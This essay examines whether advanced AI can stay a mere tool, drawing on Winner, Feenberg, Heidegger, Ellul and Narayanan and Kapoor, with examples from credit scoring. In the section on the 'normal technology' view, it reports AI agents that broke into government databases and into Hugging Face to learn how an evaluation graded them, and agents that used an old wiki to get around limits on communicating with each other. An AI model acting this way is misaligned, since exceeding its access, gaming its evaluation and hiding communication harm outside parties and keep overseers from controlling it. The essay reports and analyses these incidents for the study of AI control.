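# Whether Advanced AI Can Remain a Mere Tool

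## Tools, agents and four views of technology

A tool is something a person uses to reach an end they have chosen. Most software fits that description. A spreadsheet adds up the figures its user enters, and a search engine returns pages for its user to read. AI companies now also sell systems that take a request such as "book me a trip to Lisbon", search for flights, choose one, pay for it and report back. Some researchers and policymakers hope to get the benefits of advanced AI while keeping it a mere tool, meaning a device that serves ends people have chosen and leaves the decisions to them.

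Two debates bear on that hope. Philosophers of technology have long argued over whether tools stay subordinate to their users. AI researchers argue over whether systems that only answer questions can remain competitive with systems that act. The two groups use the word "autonomous" to mean different things.

### From tool to agent

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) breaks the ordinary view of tools into three beliefs: people know best what they have made, they keep it under firm control, and it is neutral, so the good or harm it does depends on how they use it. A tool can work by itself and still fit this view. Aristotle, whom Winner quotes, imagined a shuttle that wove by itself and a plectrum that played the harp. He still counted them as instruments, and thought that masters who had them would need no slaves.

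Researchers have not agreed on what an AI agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes the result. Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which emphasizes who controls the steps. The textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats, is much wider. It covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. Control of the steps matters most for the question of who decides, so an AI agent here means an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal someone has given it, choosing the steps itself.

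Route-finding shows how gradually a tool turns into an agent. A phone app that displays three routes to the airport leaves its user to pick one and drive. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* discusses a critique in which Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain what he meant by tool AI. If the app switches to another route when traffic builds up, the driver has given up one choice. A driver whose car keeps its lane and its distance from other cars gives up more, but still watches the road and can brake. In a self-driving car, the passenger chooses only the destination. The car selects the route, the lane, the speed and when to brake, and no passenger could approve all those choices in time. The car is therefore an agent with a very narrow task, and it is hard to say at what point the tool became an agent.

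Several scales are meant to mark the stages between tool and agent. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, draws on one with five levels. At the lowest, "tool mode", every action needs an instruction, and at the highest the system runs without human oversight. *ASTELD* places the AI agent OpenClaw as high as the fourth level, where an agent breaks a complex goal into parts and carries it out from start to finish. But a single scale combines properties that can vary separately. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, separates autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A self-driving car rates high on autonomy but low on generality because it can only drive. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject but never acts is roughly the reverse.

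Acting alone is also different from deciding. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 philosophical papers on AI agents, quotes one that distinguishes technical from decisional autonomy. An agent may search a hundred databases without supervision but then only give a person a recommendation. Conversely, a formula that takes no actions can be a de facto decision-maker, a system whose output settles what happens to someone in practice even though a person formally decides. This happens when the people who receive the output always follow it.

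### Feenberg's table

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, sorts theories of technology by their answers to two questions: whether technology is neutral or carries values, and whether its development is autonomous or under human control.

| | Autonomous: people do not steer its development | Under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: means and ends are separate | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
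| Value-laden: means bring ends with them | Substantivism | Critical theory |

To explain neutrality, Feenberg asks whether technology is more like money or religion. Money, at least at first sight, can serve any way of life, while a religion commits its followers to a particular one. Technologies may hold values through their place in a society, even if an engineer can't find any by inspecting a machine's parts. Feenberg points out that inspecting a 1,000-yen note won't reveal what makes it money either.

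Instrumentalism is the view that technology is neutral and under human control, so its effects depend on the purposes people use it for. Feenberg calls it the standard modern view and says most people hold it without reflection. His example is the American slogan that people, not guns, kill people.

Determinism also treats technology as neutral, but denies that humans control it. On this view, technical advance follows from growing knowledge of nature and serves general human needs, and society has to adapt to it. Feenberg counts Marx among its adherents, most of whom have been optimists.

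Substantivists are usually not optimistic about technology. They hold that it carries values of its own, such as efficiency, and develops by a logic people do not control, so a society that adopts modern technology also adopts a way of life. Martin Heidegger is the most famous substantivist, and later sections discuss Jacques Ellul and Winner.

Critical theory of technology, Feenberg's own position, accepts that technology carries values but holds that people can choose among designs with different values.

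Real positions don't always fit the table neatly. The encyclopedia entry "Autonomous Technology," which shares its title with Winner's book, reports that Winner came to regard technology as only semiautonomous, because people had let it drift and could in principle take control of it. Evidence can also be hard to classify. Feenberg's example is Meiji Japan, whose government had an instrumentalist plan to strengthen the country with Western technology while keeping its traditional values. The technology soon seemed to be undermining the values it was meant to serve, as a determinist would expect. Yet Feenberg leaves the case open, because observers still dispute how distinctive Japanese society has remained.

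### Two meanings of "autonomous"

When Feenberg asks whether technology is autonomous, he is asking whether people decide the next step in technical development, not whether machines act by themselves. Winner likewise uses "autonomous technology" as a general label for the idea that technology has slipped out of human control. He lists weapons systems, freeways and power networks among the things that seem to grow by their own momentum. A freeway does not act, but the complaint is that drivers, planners and governments are all unable to stop or redirect the spread of roads.

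AI engineers use "autonomy" to mean a property of a single machine at work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it in its glossary as how independently an agent acts without human intervention. Autonomy ranges from low, where an agent often pauses for approval, to high, where it decides and executes on its own.

Either kind of autonomy can occur without the other. Suppose a city council votes to admit self-driving taxis, watches the accident figures for a year, and can withdraw its permission at any meeting. The taxis are autonomous in the engineers' sense, but the technology is not autonomous in Winner's. Freeways, if Winner is right about them, are autonomous only in his sense. One kind of autonomy could also cause the other. If AI agents did most of the work of designing their successors, and people stopped reviewing that work, nobody would be directing development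 because the machines would be acting by themselves.

Winner discusses stories of living machines, from *Frankenstein* to E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", but he reads them as symbols of people who have put their own powers into their devices and lost control of them. He considered it a mistake, typical of vulgar science fiction films, to take the machine's independent life literally. Now that companies sell machines that pursue goals, the claim that machines are literally autonomous needs its own argument, because conclusions about autonomous technology do not automatically apply to autonomous machines.

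### Three ways to stop being a mere tool

A mere tool serves ends that people have chosen and leaves decisions to them. AI could fail to be a mere tool in three ways. People may openly hand decisions to an AI agent by giving it goals and letting it act on them. A system may become the de facto decision-maker even though a person still approves each outcome. Or people and organisations may change their aims to suit what the system does well. Winner calls this adjustment of human ends to the available means "reverse adaptation", and the encyclopedia entry gives space projects as an example.

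A bank that lends to consumers can go through all three. At first, a loan officer looks at an applicant's credit score, a number that estimates how likely the person is to repay. She also reads the payslips and asks about a gap in employment, and she sometimes lends to someone with a poor score or turns down someone with a good one. At this stage the score is a mere tool. Then the bank gives her more files and less time, and she starts refusing everyone below a certain number, although the score itself hasn't changed and she still signs every refusal.

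In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to determine who makes the decision when lenders rely on credit scores. A lender had refused OQ a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, the method, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. That last point mattered because EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The court held that producing a score is itself such a decision when the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could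 not give one because it generally does not know how the score was produced.

The judgment is firmer on the principle than on the facts. The judges in Luxembourg relied on a finding by the German court that referred the question, which said that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. High agreement between officers and the score also doesn't show whether the officers review the files. An officer who checks every file carefully and finds the score right will agree with it as often as one who never opens the file. The difference shows only when the score is wrong, or when the bank removes the officer and checks whether the outcomes change.

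Some banks have removed the loan officer from some lending decisions. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that supervisors held with 13 European banks, though the supervisors warn against generalising from so small a sample. According to the European Central Bank's annex to the article, AI models support human decisions in credit scoring, except for small retail loans, which banks sometimes automate. The lending company Upstart advertises that more than 91% of its loans are fully automated, with no human involvement on its side, while the lenders keep control of credit policy, business objectives and risk appetite.

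Automatic lending need not involve much agency. A system can compute a score, apply the bank's rule and pay out. It would be an AI agent in the full sense if the bank gave it a target, such as a certain return on the year's loans, and let it decide whom to approach, which documents to request, what rate to offer and when to chase late payers.

The bank's aims may shift as well. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) describes how this happened in American mortgage lending after the adoption of the FICO score, a commercial credit score. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that supports the mortgage market, adopted the score in 1995 only because it wanted lenders to be consistent in screening borrowers, that is, in accepting or refusing them. But lenders could also use the score to grade the people below the cutoff, far more finely than earlier methods had allowed,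 and they discovered that they could offer each grade a loan at a price to match the risk. Poon calls this a move from "control-by-screening" to "control-by-risk". A growing part of the industry now aimed to make risky loans at a profit instead of avoiding them. Private firms issued $37 billion of securities backed by subprime mortgages in the first quarter of 2003, and $114 billion in the first quarter of 2006.

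It is debatable how much of this the score caused. An instrumentalist can say that lenders had always wanted profit and had found a better way to get it. A substantivist can answer that nobody at Freddie Mac in 1995 chose the market that followed. Poon's history supports that claim, since the company had adopted the score out of caution, but it does not support the stronger claim that nobody could have chosen otherwise. Rating agencies and software makers had to keep working to spread the score, and Poon thinks a different solution at any point could have stopped that spread.

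The four views and the evidence bear differently on these three changes. An instrumentalist can accept an automated lender that keeps to its bank's policy, because the lender does its own work for someone else's ends, as Aristotle's shuttle would have. The important questions there are how much authority people give to agents and whether competition pushes them to give more. Whether the loan officer really decides depends on her workload, her training and what happens to her when she overrules the score. Experiments can test such things, which are hardly questions about technology in general. Reverse adaptation divides instrumentalists from substantivists most sharply, and because it takes years and involves whole industries, the evidence for it is mostly historical. The remedies differ too. A law that requires a human signature stops a bank from automating the loan outright, but the officer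 may still sign whatever the score implies. Building AI without goals would rule out agents but not de facto decision-makers, since SCHUFA's score had no goals.

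## The instrumentalist view: people choose the ends and technology serves them

Instrumentalists begin by separating ends from means. If a woman flies to Lisbon to attend a wedding, attending the wedding is her end and the flight is her means. Either can change without the other. She could take a train to the same wedding, and the same flight also carries tourists and smugglers. An engineer who knew everything about the aircraft couldn't tell why any passenger was on board. On this view, people who object to what a technology does should look to its users' purposes.

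The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this position in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). He accepted that values influence what people design and buy, but he placed those values in the people and doubted that anyone could point to a value in the object itself. Feenberg's banknote example is a reply to this kind of argument, but an instrumentalist can answer that a note is money only while people accept it, so its value still depends on what people do.

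AI agents make the separation harder to maintain. Suppose the wedding guest asks an agent for a cheap flight, and it saves her 40 euros by booking one with a nine-hour wait in Frankfurt. The agent has decided that the saving is worth nine hours of her time, a trade-off she never specified and may never have considered. An instrumentalist can fairly reply that she should have given better instructions, and that human travel agents make the same mistake. But these replies imply that she chooses the ends only as far as her instructions go, and agents are useful largely because people don't have to specify everything.

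### Responsibility and ownership

Instrumentalists also argue from responsibility. If machines only serve human purposes, the people who build, sell and use them are responsible for the harm that results. This holds even when a machine is unpredictable, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite he neither ordered nor expected.

The commentator Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, applies this reasoning to OpenAI. In September 2026 the company reported that some of its agents had entered outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, after failing to complete their assigned tasks. Higgins objects to the word "rogue" because it excuses the company from responsibility. He also claims that AI cannot take independent actions, which is harder to defend, since by his own account the agents did things OpenAI had not predicted. His conclusion that OpenAI is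 answerable doesn't depend on that claim, because it is enough that OpenAI chose to run the agents and chose what they could access.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson turned the argument into advice about design in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010). By "slaves" she meant servants that are owned but are not people. She reasoned that humans decide whether to build a robot and determine its goals, directly or by choosing how it learns, so they remain responsible for what it does. Treating it as a person would shift the blame away from them and divert care and money from actual people. Bryson did not rule out machines with a claim to rights, but she argued that people can choose whether to build them and should instead build machines to which they owe nothing. For instance, if a robot's memory is always backed up elsewhere, nobody has to enter a burning house to save the robot.

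Bryson later applied this to law with Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in "Of, for, and by the People" (2017). They warned that people could use software with legal personhood as a liability shield. A company might assign its debts to an entity with no money that no court could meaningfully punish. Catholic World News reported that Pope Leo XIV raised a similar concern on October 30, 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

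These arguments are about who should answer for a decision, and that can be someone other than whoever made it. The SCHUFA case showed how responsibility can get lost between two companies even when nobody blames a machine. Ownership doesn't guarantee control either, because a bank can own a scoring system and still follow it every time. To show that people will keep control, an instrumentalist needs to explain how AI develops and how organisations adopt it.

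### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI is a tool, will remain one for the foreseeable future, and should be treated as one. They expect its economic effects to take decades to arrive. They also argue that people should stay in control of AI, which in their view requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

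Narayanan and Kapoor count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal, and they contrast their view with the idea of AI as a separate species or a coming superintelligence. They reject technological determinism, which puts them on the human-control side of Feenberg's table. They also come close to the instrumentalist position on neutrality, because they expect AI's most serious social harms to come from people and organisations that use it to advance their own interests. However, in a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from its technical logic alone. Their original essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis.

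They argue that change will be slow because several steps separate a laboratory result from a changed economy, and each has its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the first three steps with large language models, an AI code editor, and people who make simple apps with it. His example of the last step is extremely personalised software.

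Safety limits how quickly companies can turn methods into products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. In medicine, the health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The inputs during development included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model had been using the treatment to predict the disease.

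Organisations are slow for other reasons. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, partly because much of a firm's knowledge is not written down where a model could learn it. They also distinguish access from use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day, according to the 2025 guide.

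Those figures come from before AI agents were in wide use, so they are weak evidence of how much authority people give to agents now. Even so, the historian of technology Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians in November 2026 that people were taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

### Capability, power and control

The argument about control is separate from the one about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and distinguish it from capability, which is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, takes its title from this idea.

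People who fear a loss of control expect AI to become more capable, then gain power, and then escape human direction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they dispute the second step. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on withholding power. For example, an AI system that can write a perfect payment order cannot move money unless somebody has connected it to a bank account.

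They do not propose that a person approve every action. In most settings, they argue, this destroys much of the benefit of automation, so the approver becomes a rubber stamp or a less cautious competitor wins. (The first of these failures has a research literature of its own, which a later section covers.) They prefer methods from accident prevention, computer security and the design of user interfaces:

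- Auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitors watch it as it runs and alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly.
- Fail-safes put it into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit.
- Under the principle of least privilege, it gets only the access its task requires.
- Designers make its actions reversible where they can.

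The Lisbon booking shows how these could work together. The traveller gives the agent a card with a 400-euro limit and access to her calendar but not her email. It may buy only refundable tickets, and it must ask her before accepting a wait of more than three hours. She approves none of the individual steps, and the worst it can do is waste some of her time. But the agent still chooses the flight, so it isn't a mere tool. Narayanan and Kapoor defend something weaker, a machine that makes many decisions within limits that people set and can change.

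Narayanan and Kapoor predict that setting those limits will become a growing part of human work. Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs were manual labour, whereas factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. As AI takes over more mental tasks, people would similarly spend more of their time overseeing it and specifying what they want from it. Specifying this is hard, as anyone who has commissioned software knows, and the nine-hour wait in Frankfurt is a small example of failing to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that companies will always be tempted to let AI do the whole job, with no people between one system and the next. They think the resulting errors will discourage this, since poorly controlled AI will not make business sense.

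### What the authors said would prove them wrong

The original essay predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that chess rewards fast calculation, and a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it, but they believe few important tasks are like this. They also call how quickly people adopt new AI applications a key measure to watch, because very fast adoption in high-stakes work could happen before regulators can respond.

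In the guide they say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because the view concerns what happens after the breakthrough. They make a partial exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to using powerful AI in the world lie mostly outside its technical design. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026) was calling the framework correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine learning researchers in Seoul. He told his audience to take the possibility seriously, but denied that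 any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

As agents have spread, Kapoor and Narayanan have focused more on reliability and safety. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a February paper they co-wrote urges developers to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted their account of jobs but not their account of risk, partly because AI has abilities that its own developers fail to foresee. They replied in May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, stating that slow adoption supports only the claim about jobs. A criminal who wants to use AI for an attack doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise itself. The danger depends on whether attackers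 or defenders gain more from a new capability. They want governments to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets, and they expect bans on powerful models to provide a few months' delay at most.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published their longest piece on safety since the original essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. It discusses cases in which AI agents escaped their developers' control during testing. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents got around restrictions on communicating with each other by using an old wiki. Many AI safety researchers treated the incidents mainly as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan present their view as a middle ground between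 these researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

The Hugging Face incident supports the framework's emphasis on power, because the agents could do damage only once they had internet access. But it fits badly with the claim in the 2025 guide that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this gives institutions many chances to intervene. The agents attacked an outside company during a test, so slow adoption did not protect it. One could count running agents with a route to the internet as deployment, but then a developer can deploy AI in an afternoon without a customer, a regulator or a redesigned factory, and most of the speed limits in the original essay do not apply.

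### Two objections

A technology can spread slowly and still end up beyond anyone's control. Winner thought this had happened with freeways, and American mortgage lenders changed their aims over roughly a decade after adopting the FICO score. A slow spread gives people time to respond but doesn't ensure that they will. Kapoor and Narayanan largely grant this, since the guide treats their economic and safety arguments as separate, so readers can accept one without the other. Their case for lasting control rests on incentives and regulation.

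Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show a mixed record of controlling technology. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well. Cruise and Uber took more risks, and Cruise lost its licence while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributed to success in these cases. Social media companies, however, competed to build stronger recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. The two authors argue that the outcomes differed because everyone can see a car crash and tell whose car it was, whereas researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms have affected users. If that is right, people will control AI best where its failures are visible and traceable. A tool that slowly changes a bank's lending goals would be among the hardest to control.

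The other objection is that a machine that plans differs in kind from electricity, because it may look for ways around its limits, which a generator does not do. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay that shares its title with several others, makes a general case along these lines. It attributes the original essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true, and calls for urgent technical progress on alignment. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) disputes the prediction that people will move into controlling AI. That can happen only if AI is worse than people at controlling AI, and theahura has heard no reason to think it will be. A company could pay managers to let it record them at work and train a model on the recordings.

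Narayanan and Kapoor already accept part of this. Their list of controls includes AI systems that judge the actions of other systems, with simpler, more reliable ones overseeing more capable ones. Someone still has to choose the goals and answer for the outcome, and they would say that this remains a human job however many layers of software lie beneath it. They add that a person who uses AI is more capable than the same person without it, so the comparison should be between AI alone and people with AI. This reply is strong wherever people contribute something to the joint result, but it fails for tasks like chess, where a person does best by deferring to the AI. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many tasks will become like chess, and that number is likely to rise as AI improves.

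An AI system can also take over a decision without acting. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan himself envisions chief executives deferring big decisions to AI oracles, which answer questions but do not act, and that it is odd to call this normal. A more serious problem is that if a chief executive always follows the oracle's advice, the oracle in effect makes the decisions. Least privilege would not prevent this, because the oracle needs no access beyond the ability to advise her.

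### Is a tool, or ought to be one

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people "can and should" stay in control of. Evidence against "can" need not be evidence against "should". The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that developers control their agents now, and also a reason for them to try harder. Bryson's advice likewise matters more if engineers could build a machine with a claim to rights than if they couldn't. Critics can therefore dispute that AI is a tool under human control and still agree that it should be. *AI is Not Normal Technology* supports keeping people in charge, but says this will take research that nobody has finished.

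The prescription depends on the description in one respect, because advice to keep AI a tool is useful only if people can follow it and rivals who ignore it don't drive them out of business. Mixing the two also makes the framework harder to test. The guide calls the framework as much a prescription as a prediction, on the grounds that human choices could still produce very different futures. If people do lose control of AI, a defender can say that they ignored the advice. The forecasts about elections and persuasion don't solve this, because they concern what AI can do, which the guide distinguishes from how much power it has. A test of control would have to look at whether an organisation that relies on an AI system can still overrule it, change its goal or switch it off, and what the organisation would lose by doing so.

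## The substantivist view: technology reshapes the ends it was meant to serve

Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner all argued that modern technology changes what people want from it, and their arguments don't depend on machines disobeying. Suppose a company's managers can overrule their AI system, give it a new goal or switch it off, and can bear the consequences. A substantivist would still ask where the new goal came from. If the managers only consider goals that the system is good at pursuing, their control over it matters less than it seems to.

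### Heidegger: correct, but not yet true

Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, starts from two statements he thinks everyone accepts, that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. He calls this the instrumental definition and agrees that it is correct, for a radar station as well as a weather vane. But he objects that a correct statement about a thing can leave out what the thing essentially is, and he reserves the word "true" for statements that show that essence. For example, it is correct to call a wedding a legal contract, but that description leaves out what the wedding means to the people there.

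In Heidegger's view, the instrumental definition leaves out how a technology makes the world appear to people, which he calls "revealing". A silversmith who makes a chalice brings together the silver, the shape and the rite it will serve, and lets something appear that was not there before. Modern technology instead makes nature appear as a source of energy that people can extract and store. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, whereas a mining company sees land as a coal deposit. The old wooden bridge over the Rhine left the river as it was, but for the operators of a hydroelectric plant the river is a source of water pressure. Even as part of the landscape, Heidegger argues, the Rhine is there for tour groups sent by the holiday industry.

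Heidegger calls things that people see in this way "standing-reserve", or stock waiting for use. An airliner on the runway is standing-reserve because it matters only as transport ready to depart. "Enframing" is his name for the general way of seeing that turns everything into such stock. Nobody decided to adopt it, and it includes people too. Heidegger noticed that people already talked about "human resources". A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now serves a lumber industry that needs cellulose to make paper for newspapers and magazines.

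If the argument holds for AI, people will increasingly treat writing, conversation and skill as material to collect and process. A clear example would be the company theahura imagined, which trains a model on recordings of its managers. This would be true even if the model only answered questions and always obeyed. Heidegger believed that people are most at technology's mercy when they consider it neutral, and that they want to master it more urgently as it threatens to slip from their control. He would probably have seen the plan to keep AI a mere tool as another sign of the attitude that worried him.

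Heidegger draws too sharp a historical contrast. Medieval millers dammed streams and kept the water in ponds until they needed it, so people were storing natural energy long before they built turbines. He could answer that the millers did not see the whole world as stock, but that is a claim about how people long dead thought, and he supports it mainly with Greek etymology and a poem by Hölderlin. He is less fatalistic than his reputation suggests. He writes that the way of seeing he describes is "never a fate that compels", and that people begin to free themselves from it by noticing it, though this gives engineers and legislators little practical guidance.

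### Ellul and the one best way

Ellul wrote about institutions. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964; first published in French in 1954) defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. This includes machines, but also filing systems, propaganda campaigns and training programmes for athletes.

Earlier societies also had techniques, but Ellul argues that these were local, spread slowly and mattered less than custom or religion. A Roman who disliked his civilisation could go and live as a hermit, and the law could do little to stop him. Around the end of the eighteenth century, several conditions happened to coincide, including a growing population and a society that was easy to reshape, and technique began to spread into every area of life.

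Ellul gives modern technique six characteristics, of which automatism bears most directly on who decides. Once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, he says, they no longer choose between them, any more than they choose whether 4 is greater than 3. In his view, the person who adopts the more efficient method is merely "a device for recording effects and results", and a machine could do the same job. People who resist meet with anger. Ellul mentions a union leader who drew fierce protest for calling productivity a social scourge in times of recession, because he had put a personal judgment before a technical one.

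If Ellul is right, people will lose decisions to AI at every task where it becomes measurably better, without ever choosing to give them up. Suppose a bank finds that 5% of the loans its officers approve go unpaid, but only 4% of those its model approves. The director may call a meeting and the minutes may record a decision to use the model, but in Ellul's view the lower default rate has already determined the outcome.

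The comparison with 3 and 4 works only when there is a single scale. If the model also turns away more people who would have repaid, the director has to weigh one kind of error against the other. Ellul himself mentions industries that concentrated their plants as far as they could and later tried to disperse them, because concentration had proved less efficient from another point of view. Somebody has to choose the point of view, and they can't do that by arithmetic, so automatism is convincing only where people have already settled what to measure.

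Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, applies all six characteristics to AI. The other five are:

- Self-augmentation: techniques create problems that people solve with further techniques, so their use keeps growing. Heystee's example is software that processes language, which people developed to cope with the mass of data that earlier computing had produced.
- Monism: techniques form a single whole, and nobody can keep the good uses and discard the bad. Ellul claims that nuclear research had to pass through the bomb before it could reach the power station.
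- The linking of techniques: one technique makes others necessary. Factories with productive machines needed new commercial methods to sell their goods and a workforce in the cities, and the cities then needed planning and mass entertainment to make life there tolerable.
- Universalism: technique spreads to every country and every part of life, including art, which now depends on finance and telecommunications.
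- Autonomy: technique develops according to its own requirements, whatever the economic or political situation, and people judge it only by technical standards. Ellul treats this as the result of the other five.

Ellul's monism implies that powerful AI that only answers questions and powerful AI that acts would arrive together, so anyone who hopes for only the first kind has to reject it. His nuclear example is weak evidence for monism. Enrico Fermi's team ran a reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test, although they built it for the bomb project. Canada and West Germany later built nuclear power stations without making bombs. Military and civilian research shared money and knowledge, but the history doesn't show that one had to come before the other.

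In his last chapter, Ellul claims that people have lost sight of their ends because their means have grown so large. Even comfort and better living standards no longer seem to be the purpose of all the effort. He considers two remedies that technicians had proposed. One was to build "thinking machines" to help people manage their technical surroundings, which he dismisses as technique of a second degree. The same objection would apply to Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to have simple AI systems watch over more capable ones. The other remedy was to calculate human needs mathematically and make them the goal. Ellul objects that this would leave out whatever people could not measure. Developers face a version of this problem when they train AI systems on numerical ratings of the systems' answers, since raters can score only what they notice.

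### Winner: the means to the means

Winner drew heavily on Ellul but wanted to explain how technology gets out of control without appealing to "any occult force". One mechanism he describes in *Autonomous Technology* is the technological imperative. A technology works only when its surroundings meet its requirements, so people who want it have to rebuild those surroundings. Cars need factories, mechanics, fuel and highways. Hearts became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them. Winner compares having a technology to having a child, because one decision commits people to many later ones that they can't foresee. Refusing the later ones soon looks irrational. In a society that runs on electricity, someone who opposes building enough power stations seems malicious or mad.

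Narayanan and Kapoor take the slow spread of electric power through factories as a sign that people have time to adapt. Winner's argument suggests that the owners spent that time refitting their businesses to suit the new source of power. Both readings fit the facts, but if Winner is right, slow adoption can leave a society more committed to the technology, because by the end few people remember how to run the old kind of factory. With AI, companies would connect agents to their accounts and write down what their staff know so that models could use it. They would also stop training people for the work the agents had taken over, so although they could still switch the agents off, nobody would be left to do that work.

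This leads to reverse adaptation, the adjustment of ends to means. A wish to get around becomes a wish to own a car, and a wish to talk to distant friends becomes a need for a national telephone system. Winner remarks that each time he turns on his typewriter, he votes for everything the New York electricity company Consolidated Edison does.

His account of measurement also fills the gap in Ellul's argument about choice. In the 1970s, American college entrance examinations were multiple-choice, marked by computer, and did not test writing. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers said schools would not value writing unless the examination required it. Nobody had decided that writing mattered less, but the schools adapted to what the examination measured. The same thing can happen to the bank director. She knows how many of her borrowers fail to repay because the bank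 records it, but she will rarely learn how many of the people she refused would have repaid. Because she has a figure only for the bad loans, the comparison between 4% and 5% looks more decisive than it is.

Winner's remaining argument concerns what he calls the loss of agency. In large, complex systems, it becomes hard to find anyone who made a decision. A presidential panel that studied the Pentagon in the late 1960s often could not discover where important decisions had been made. Adolf Eichmann organised the trains to the death camps, but at his trial in Jerusalem his lawyers presented him as a small cog. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers said much the same when the US Army tried him for the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, while his superiors said they had not known what was happening. Winner points out that closeness to the deed and distance from it both served as excuses.

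Both courts nevertheless convicted, so complexity does not prevent people from assigning blame afterwards. Winner worried more that people who do not feel responsible will show less restraint beforehand. He describes the automated battlefield in Indochina, where sensors could not distinguish a truck full of arms from a school bus and the operator might sit in an air-conditioned trailer hundreds of miles away. A retired general who had taken part in war games reported that officers whose weapons killed at a distance were much more willing to use massive firepower. This was one man's impression of war games, and Winner knew of no rigorous studies.

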